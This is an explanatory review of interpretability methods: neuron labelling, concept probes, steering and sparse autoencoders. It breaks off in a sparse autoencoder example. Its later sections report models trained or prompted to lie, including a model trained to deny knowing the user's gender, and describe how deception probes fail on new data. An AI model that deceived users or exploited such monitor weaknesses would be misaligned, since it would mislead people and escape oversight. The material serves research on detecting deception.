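Single neurons are a useful test of how much accuracy is lost by using names, because any inaccuracy must come from the description rather than from how the network was divided into parts. For years, names seemed to fit neurons poorly, especially in language models, and much of the field moved on to other units. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had worked on several of the early studies, argued that the poor results were due to bad tools rather than the neurons themselves.

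### Naming a neuron by overlap

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, made the naming automatic for image networks. A neuron in such a network, which they call a unit, scans the whole picture and produces a map of activations, one for each position. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each of 1,197 concepts. The concepts are colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes.
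2. Find the level that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
3. Scale each map up to the size of its image and keep the region above that level. Call this region *M*.
4. Compare *M* with *L*, the region that people marked for a concept, by computing the intersection over union:
   IoU = |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|
   where | | counts pixels, added up over the images.
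5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, as long as that IoU is above 0.04.

The cut-off is very low. Suppose a unit's region covers 100,000 pixels, lamps cover 60,000, and the two overlap on 10,000. The IoU is 10,000 / (100,000 + 60,000 − 10,000), or about 0.067. The unit passes and gets the name "lamp", although 90% of its strong activation lies outside any lamp and 83% of the lamp area does not strongly activate it. Since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), this unit has an F1 score of 0.125, and a unit exactly at the cut-off has an F1 of 0.08.

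An accurate name can also get a low IoU, because the method fixes every unit's region at 0.5% of the total area. If sky covers 5% of the area, a unit that fires only on sky can score at most 0.10. Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changed how many units got names but not which networks ranked higher, so the score is better for comparing networks than for judging whether a particular name is accurate.

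They therefore also had raters look at the 15 image patches that most strongly activated each unit in AlexNet, an early image network, and judge whether a phrase described most of them. The last column below is the product of the other two and gives a rough share of all units.

| Layer | Units with a meaning that people agreed on | Automatic names accepted for those units | Share of all units with an accepted automatic name |
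|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 37% | 22% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 28% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 35% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 40% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 71% | 54% |

People accepted the automatic names for a little over half of the units in the last of these layers, and the test covered only the strongest activations. They accepted names written by people more often, at 91% in layer 5.

Part of the shortfall comes from gaps in the list of concepts. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, warn that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but the list lacks. The program's closest match for one unit that people had called "horizontal lines" was "crosswalk". The problem is worse in early layers, which respond mostly to colours and textures, than in later layers, where most of the interpretable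 units detect objects.

Still, the names had some basis in the individual neurons. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of layer 5 with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that the rest of the network could undo the mixing and give exactly the same answers. The number of different concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. If concepts lay equally along every direction, the mixtures would have matched just as many. Something about training aligns concepts with individual neurons, at least in this network.

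### Longer names

One improvement is to allow more than one concept per name. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) described units with logical formulas built from AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". *CoSy* (2024) describes the search, which starts with single concepts, combines the best ones with further concepts, keeps the few formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length.

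In the lamp example, suppose candles cover 20,000 pixels and share 12,000 of them with the unit's region. The name "lamp OR candle" then covers 80,000 pixels, of which 22,000 overlap with the region, and the IoU rises from 0.067 to 0.139. If 30,000 of the name's pixels outside the overlap belong to lamps in daylight scenes, adding "AND NOT daylight" raises the IoU to 0.172. This is more than double the original IoU, but the name still leaves 78% of the region where the unit activates strongly uncovered.

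Mu and Andreas saw a similar kind of gain on real units, where the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten, though a formula that long barely works as a name. Some gain is to be expected, because a search that allows longer formulas can still choose a shorter one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the search may miss the best formula, so the best achievable IoU could be higher.

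The formulas did reveal patterns that single names had missed. Many image units detected abstract but coherent concepts, while others detected several unrelated ones. In a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, neurons had learned shallow cues from quirks in the training data, and the model did worse when those neurons fired. Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to make "copy-paste" changes to inputs that altered the model's answer in predictable ways. This is evidence that the formulas reflect what causes the model's behavior, which overlap alone cannot show.

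However, all these names describe only a neuron's highest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, therefore divided activations into several ranges and searched for a formula for each. This describes each neuron more completely, but with several formulas instead of one.

### Pictures in place of names

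Feature visualisation produces a picture, so it needs no list of concepts. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a chosen unit's activation. The resulting synthetic image, often a swirl of eyes, fur or wheels, is supposed to show what the unit responds to.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested whether images help people predict what activates a unit. People saw either synthetic images for a unit or photographs that activated it strongly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. With only one example, the figures dropped to 65% and 73%.

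The photographs were both the plainer and the better explanation. They had an advantage, since the test images were photographs too, but the comparison is still reasonable because people normally want to predict a network's behaviour on natural images.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, and the most recent ones seemed harder.

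Synthetic images can also mislead. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that feature visualisation produced whatever pattern the researchers chose, while the networks treated natural photographs as before. This is possible because feature visualisation starts from noise and passes through images that look nothing like photographs, which a network can process differently. They found such differences in ordinary networks as well, so the problem does not require tampering.

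### Labels written by GPT-4

The language model GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons in its MLP layers, far too many for people to name. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 name them instead. GPT-4 read passages with a neuron's activation written beside each token and produced a phrase such as "references to movies". The researchers then used simulation scoring to measure how well the phrase predicted the neuron's activations in other passages. Even by their most generous measure, only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

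Even the best of these labels did poorly when Huang and colleagues tested their precision, recall and causal faithfulness. Those tests are demanding, and someone who wants only a hint about where to look might accept labels that fail them. Huang and colleagues also questioned whether natural language is a good medium for explanations and whether neurons are the right thing to explain.

Two years earlier, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) had reported another problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran a large set of sentences through BERT, an early language model, picked a neuron in its final layer, and read the sentences that activated it most. These sentences often had an obvious theme, but with another set of sentences, the same neuron often had a different theme.

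For example, a neuron's top sentences in a collection of film reviews might all praise an actor, while its top sentences in an encyclopaedia all give dates of battles. A researcher with only the reviews would name it "praise for actors" and find plenty of support. Many neurons look simple within one collection because each collection covers only a small part of possible English. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion for directions, so switching from neurons to other units does not remove it. They recommend distinguishing concepts that hold within one dataset from those that hold everywhere.

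### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Cammarata disputes most of this history, including his own part in it, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He started the GPT-2 labelling project at OpenAI and co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which supplied the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. He now works at the start-up Goodfire.

His main estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Each neuron in the model has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activation, and each pole can have its own job. Roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, often along with small, related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

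The newer figure and the 1.7% for GPT-2 XL measure different things, so the gap between them is not a fifty-fold improvement. The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose labels predicted their activations well, while the newer figure is the share of poles whose activations seem, on inspection, to belong together. A pole can have a single function that nobody has yet described precisely. The models also differ, and counting by poles turns a neuron with a different function at each end into two clean units.

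Much of Cammarata's other evidence comes from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He found versions of the network broadly legible across a 300-fold range of sizes.

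Cammarata also re-examined the famous examples, including a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. It had seemed a clear case of one neuron doing two unrelated jobs. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), by the Chinese technology site Leiphone, reports that he now thinks it detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat all raise its activation, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it. He says earlier synthetic images did not show this because the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that the program kept drifting towards whiskers and fur.

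If he is right, the familiar name "V shape" was always available, but researchers had been trying the names of objects. The concept list in *Network Dissection* had no category for shapes either, so its program would have had to use some other label. The error in this case came from choosing the wrong ordinary words, not from ordinary words being too imprecise.

But a broad name can cover almost any set of examples, so "V shape" also needs a precision check, since many V shapes may not activate the neuron. The finding that round things push the neuron's activation in the opposite direction is better evidence for the name than the list of pointed things, because it is harder to get by interpreting the name loosely.

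### Neurons that grow like branches

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those, as training proceeds. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Leiphone gives an example from images, in which a neuron first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

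This account helps explain the mixtures but doesn't make them much easier to label. Each step from rapeseed to broccoli makes sense, but a short phrase that covers both will be vague or incomplete, so an accurate description has to mention the branches. Because a chain of plausible steps can connect most pairs of things, a neuron's history during training is much stronger evidence for recursive generalization than a story made up afterwards. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way wherever he has looked.

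To test the rival explanation, superposition, he cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch, Leiphone reports. The ten neurons had broader but coherent functions. For example, a single neuron detected curves and rings, where there had been ten detectors for curves at different angles. Superposition might have led one to expect neurons that combined unrelated features.

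Curves may not be a hard test of how well names fit single neurons. In the toy network that Elhage and colleagues studied, only rare properties shared neurons. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so a layer that handles them is one of the less likely places to find superposition.

The human studies are harder to reconcile with his view. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no newer network easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, even when people saw natural photographs, so faulty synthetic images cannot fully explain this. They sampled units from many layers and scored people's predictions, whereas Cammarata's most striking figure is for the last layer and relies on researchers' judgement that a neuron is easy to interpret. *Network Dissection* found more concept detectors in newer networks than in GoogLeNet. But Bau and colleagues also found that widening a layer can increase the count,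 so that comparison is not decisive either.

### How much weight can the 90% bear?

Cammarata cautions that his figure depends on whether weak activations are included, on the layer, and on what counts as one thing, such as whether the same idiom in two languages is one job or two. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Looking only at strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are free of arbitrary mixtures, but his samples were small.

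Tools can also make a neuron's name seem less accurate than it is. Some activations of the *Titanic* neuron seemed unrelated to ships because the tool assessed context using only earlier words. Cammarata then noticed that the next word was often "boat". He kept a rough number in the essay because early readers felt lost without one, but he advises against relying on it too heavily.

The essay had many admirers, but other researchers were less impressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises objections that MIT Technology Review gathered. Chris Potts of Stanford, one of Huang's co-authors on the GPT-2 study, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on modular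 addition, found the essay interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing how the neurons work together to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### The tests that followed

In November, Goodfire published measurements to go with the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The network therefore seems to depend most on strong activations, which supports Cammarata's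 habit of concentrating on them.

They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and tested these in several ways:

- Given a description, a model could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage, as against random text, with 95% accuracy.
- When they switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired in this way. This applies to strong activations.
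- From a description, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text.

The 73% figure is the most informative of these because it measures whether the description is good enough for the rest of the network to use. Most GPT-2 labels had no comparable evidence. The 95% figure is easier to overrate because random text seldom contains near misses, and for a neuron that fires rarely, the description's precision in ordinary text could be far lower.

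Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single important function, some have a few, and some are genuinely polysemantic. They concede that this classification can depend on what counts as a single concept.

How well a name fits may also depend on the texts used, as Bolukbasi and colleagues would have predicted. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what documents Goodfire used and suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. People want explanations of networks largely to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a description that holds only for ordinary text is least reliable.

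Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that researchers had also made the mistake of studying what makes a neuron fire instead of what it outputs. An MLP neuron always adds the same list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the model's running total. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automatic description of when it fires does not include the name.

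In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. This may partly explain why Huang and colleagues never changed an answer by swapping a single neuron. A label can correctly describe what a neuron contributes even when that contribution is too small to change the answer on its own.

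*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in error within 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. Larger models need more neurons, though these are a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
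| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when all its active neurons are counted. Goodfire did not prune one expert, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the share of active neurons that Goodfire had kept rose from about 8% to about 18%. But ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. These results do not test the 90% estimate, for which inneratom-ai is preparing a separate study.

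Good names alone would not make a large model readable. Explaining a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model takes 286,000 neurons, so even with a perfect five-word label for each, the explanation would run to about 1.4 million words. A reader with a specific question may need far fewer words. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful.

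## Do concept probes show what a network uses?

To build a concept probe, researchers start with words, such as "refund request" or "deception", and look for a direction in the activations that matches them. This reverses the order used to name a neuron, where researchers start with a part of the network and look for words that fit it. A probe's label is easy to read because a person chose it, but it is harder to establish that the label accurately describes the direction.

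### Training a probe

The researcher collects inputs that contain the concept and inputs that do not, runs the network on both, and records the activations at one layer. A linear probe then gives each activation *h* the score

*w* · *h* + *b*

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each neuron, and *b* is a constant. The weights define the probe's direction. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compare two common ways to find it. Logistic regression adjusts *w* and *b* until the scores separate the two groups of examples as well as possible. The difference-of-means method simply subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it.

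The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random example with the concept higher than a random example without it. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards has an AUROC of 0.

The shop network from earlier shows how a probe can go wrong. The first number in its activation encodes the language (+10 for French, −10 for English), and the second encodes whether the customer wants a refund (+1 for yes, −1 for no). The owner builds a difference-of-means probe from some refund requests and a random sample of all messages, which has an average activation of (0, 0).

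If the refund requests are split equally between the two languages, their average is (0, 1), which is the right direction. If they all come from French customers, their average is (10, 1). Scaled to length 1, that is (0.995, 0.0995), which points almost entirely along the language axis.

| Message | Activation | Score from the balanced probe | Score from the French-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, refund | (10, 1) | 1 | 10.05 |
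| French, no refund | (10, −1) | −1 | 9.85 |
| English, refund | (−10, 1) | 1 | −9.85 |
| English, no refund | (−10, −1) | −1 | −10.05 |

The owner would call both of these "refund request" probes. The French-only probe has an AUROC of 1 when the test messages are French refund requests and English messages about other things, and an AUROC of 0 when they are English refund requests and French messages about other things.

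### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, went a step further and asked how much a concept affects a network's output. They train a linear classifier to separate the activations for examples of a concept, such as striped things, from those for random pictures. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, *v*. They then measure how the score for a class, such as "zebra", changes when the activation moves a tiny step along *v*:

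*S* = ∇*z*(*h*) · *v*

Here *z* is the class score, ∇*z* lists how steeply *z* rises with each neuron, and *v* has length 1. *S*, the directional derivative, is positive if slightly more of the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which *S* is positive.

Suppose the shop network's score for including a refund form is three times its second number, so that ∇*z* is (0, 3) for every message. The correct refund direction, (0, 1), then correctly gives *S* = 3, and a pure language direction, (1, 0), correctly gives 0. The French-only direction gives 0.0995 × 3, or about 0.3. Because this is positive for every message, the direction gets a TCAV score of 100%, the same as the correct refund direction. If the owner had labelled the same examples "French", the result would have implied that writing in French helps a customer get a refund form.

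Even a random set of pictures produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and use a *t*-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. The test removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras in one layer of a network, and kept "striped". It would not remove the French-only direction, because the fault there is in the concept examples, which stay the same in every run.

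The method can work well with clean examples. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were correct. They then tested each network without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. They also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network. These people correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time.

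### What a high score can mean

A successful probe is often taken as evidence for three different claims, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The activation contains the information | Train the same kind of probe on meaningless labels and compare |
| The network uses the information | Remove it and see whether the output changes |
| The direction means what its name says | Use data in which the concept no longer occurs with its usual companions |

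In the shop network, the activation encodes which language the message is in, but the network does not use that information to decide on refund forms. The French-only probe fails the test in the last row.

### Control tasks

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, in which case its accuracy is little evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its activation. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

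| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the meaningless one, so its extra flexibility mostly helped it memorise. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

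*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag. Part of the gap between the accuracies may therefore come from the choice of control task.

Researchers can design a control to test for a specific shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted. Activations from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. To test for this, the paper compares each probe with a control whose labels are shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main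 analysis beat their controls, which shows that position alone does not explain their performance.

### Removing the information

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether the language model BERT uses the information that probes can read from it. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the components of the activations along the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

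Removing any directions might hurt the model, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common answer | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
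| Names of people, places, etc. | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 7% | 12% |

Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much BERT relied on the information. The probe for the start of a phrase beat guessing by 26 points, yet removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Removing information about names lowered it by 11 points, although the probe for names beat guessing by only 7.

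The result for phrases applies only to BERT's final layer, and the model may have used the information in earlier layers. The result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in these tests. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about phrase ends lowered BERT's score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for removing random directions.

The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks. Removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing that many random dimensions did almost as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct grammatical relations back to the model and retrained its last step, accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the removal had destroyed other information too. In the same test for part of speech, accuracy recovered fully.

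### Separating a concept from its companions

A network may use a direction that researchers have mislabeled. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) illustrates this with a game. The prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model should give the true number to an ally and the false one to a rival. One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards, lied to rivals every time.

Jayabahu trained a "truth" probe only on conversations with allies, where the true number and the number the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the data doesn't determine which of the two the probe measures. In conversations with rivals, they are always opposite, and the probe's AUROC at the final layer was 0.006, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

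The better probe could still read the true number easily, so the 0.006 alone doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The comparison has limits, because the better probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled conversations with rivals. The number was also in the prompt, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of it.

### Deception probes on new data

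This confusion matters most for probes that are meant to catch a model lying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published the best-known design in 2025, and Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it works:

1. Tell the model to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one.
2. In both cases, put the same true statement in its mouth, such as a fact about the blue whale.
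3. Discard the last five tokens, so that the probe cannot learn from whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. Train a logistic regression on the remaining activations to tell which instruction the model had.
5. Score a new answer by averaging over its tokens.

Because only the instruction differs, the probe should pick up an intention to deceive. In early results, it achieved AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new tests such as concealed insider trading. The paper also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the code didn't set the cut-off the way the paper described. When they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

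The probe has done worse on more varied data. Natarajan and colleagues tested the same design on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers, and its average AUROC was 0.689. On questions where the model lies under pressure about facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing. Probes trained on part of each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So a linear probe could nearly always separate the answers within a dataset, but the direction learned from simple facts often separated them poorly. Some of the near-perfect probes may rely on quirks of their datasets.

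Bajwa and Poesio saw a similar drop in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Their best deception probe's AUROC fell from 1.000 on held-out examples of the training data to 0.722 on two new datasets combined. Most probes stayed above 0.95 on the dataset where, as in training, honest and deceptive examples differed only in their instructions. Nearly all the loss came from the other dataset, where the answers themselves differed and the best probe reached 0.706. The Apollo probe had scored 0.964 on that dataset with a 70-billion-parameter model, so model size may matter too.

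The models in these studies mostly lied because a prompt told them to or gave them a reason to. Cooney and colleagues also built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. One was trained to assume that the user is a woman and use feminine word endings when translating into French, but to deny knowing the user's gender. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a cut-off that no longer suited the models. The probe also did poorly when a prompt produced the same behaviour, so training was not the only cause.

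### What the probes were measuring

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the reason. They asked models questions while the models played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and compared the answers with the models' normal, correct ones. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested did well. But the instruction to play a character always came with a false answer, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction. They therefore placed the true and false answers after the same instruction.

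They also tested whether the probes confuse truth with obedience. For example, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Normal prompt for true answers, character for false | Same character for both | Truth against obedience |
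|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of these "lie detectors" partly detected disobedience. Only one of the eight earlier probes beat chance in the last column, and that probe ranked answers backwards in the first column.

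The bottom row shows the researchers' own probe. They designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score in the last column is no surprise. Its results on the characters are better evidence, and because this probe is also linear, they suggest that the problem lay largely in the training examples.

Von Klinski and colleagues count false answers given in character as lies because they still mislead users, though one could object that an actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying and that a probe which follows the character's beliefs has not failed. They also expect to find more misleading companions. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was near perfect on all three of their tests for known companions but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character instruction.

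More encouragingly, *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies had an average AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. However, the models tested had at most 3.8 billion parameters and lied on instruction, and the probe may have detected something that correlates with lying and persists across languages. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists transfer between datasets as a challenge for truth probes, and cites work in which paraphrases and typing errors affected them. Researchers disagree about whether models represent truth along one direction or several.

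### When a direction fails to steer

If a direction carries a concept that the network uses, adding that direction to the activations should change what the network does. Researchers call this steering and use it to test causal faithfulness. The best direction for detecting a concept is often not the best one for steering. Bajwa and Poesio found that for deception and for high-stakes situations, logistic regression gave the best direction for detection on new data, while difference of means gave the best one for steering. For sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong, difference of means was best for detection and a variant of logistic regression was best for steering.

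One likely reason is that a detector can use a neuron just to cancel noise. Suppose one neuron carries a concept plus some noise, and another carries only the same noise. A good detector subtracts the second from the first. Adding that detector's direction to an activation therefore also lowers the second neuron's value, although that neuron has nothing to do with the concept.

Steering can also change a model's judgement without changing its behaviour much. Bajwa and Poesio steered a model while it read ordinary, low-stakes conversations, and its judgement of whether the stakes were high shifted by up to 1.34 times the typical gap between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. When they applied equally strong steering while the model wrote a reply, another model's rating of how high-stakes the reply was rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10. The researchers had not checked those ratings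 against human ones.

Steering results also vary between behaviours. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of behaviours and personality traits. Steering usually has the intended effect on average, but on some inputs it has no effect or the opposite effect. It was more reliable when the training pairs all pointed in similar directions and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the average direction, both of which can be measured before steering.

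Braun also found that different wordings of the training prompts gave clearly different directions that steered about equally well, so a direction that steers successfully may not be the only one for its concept. Failure to steer doesn't rule out that the network uses the concept, because it might do so in a way that no single direction captures. Braun explains much of the unreliability of steering this way.

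### Only the concepts someone chose

A probe can find only what its maker decided to look for. If the shop network also tracked whether a customer was angry, probes for language and refunds would not reveal it. Tests of a probe have the same limit, because researchers can separate a concept only from the correlated concepts they have thought of. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find features without choosing the concepts in advance.

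A probe makes a definite prediction about every input, so anyone with labelled data can measure how often it is wrong. Few other explanations of network internals can be tested so directly. Researchers learned from such tests that the Apollo probe catches 73.2% of lies rather than 96%. Measured error rates also make it easy to calculate what share of flagged answers will be deceptive. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive and the probe wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, only about 7% of the answers it flags will be deceptive.

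Such an error rate is only as reliable as the labels and holds only for similar data. For deception, the labels themselves are uncertain. A model trained to say that the sky is green may believe it or may repeat it by habit, and it isn't lying in either case. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of earlier models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them believed anything different from what they said.

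## What does a sparse dictionary leave out?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from activations alone, without the labelled examples a concept probe needs, and people try to name the directions afterwards. But an SAE only approximates the activations, and what it omits matters for some of the tasks people most want to use it for.

### Three features and an error

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a list *z* with one number for each feature, nearly all of them zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features to get a reconstruction, *ĥ*:

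*z* = σ(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

*ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

The function σ sets weak values to zero, and the *W*s and *b*s are weights. Training adjusts these weights to reduce a loss such as

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where λ is the price of each active feature. Some versions penalise the total strength of the active features instead, or keep only a fixed number of the strongest.

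In this invented example, an SAE splits an activation of four neurons into three features plus an error. Each feature is a direction of length 1.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × feature A | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 × feature B | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 1 × feature C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Reconstruction | 3.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
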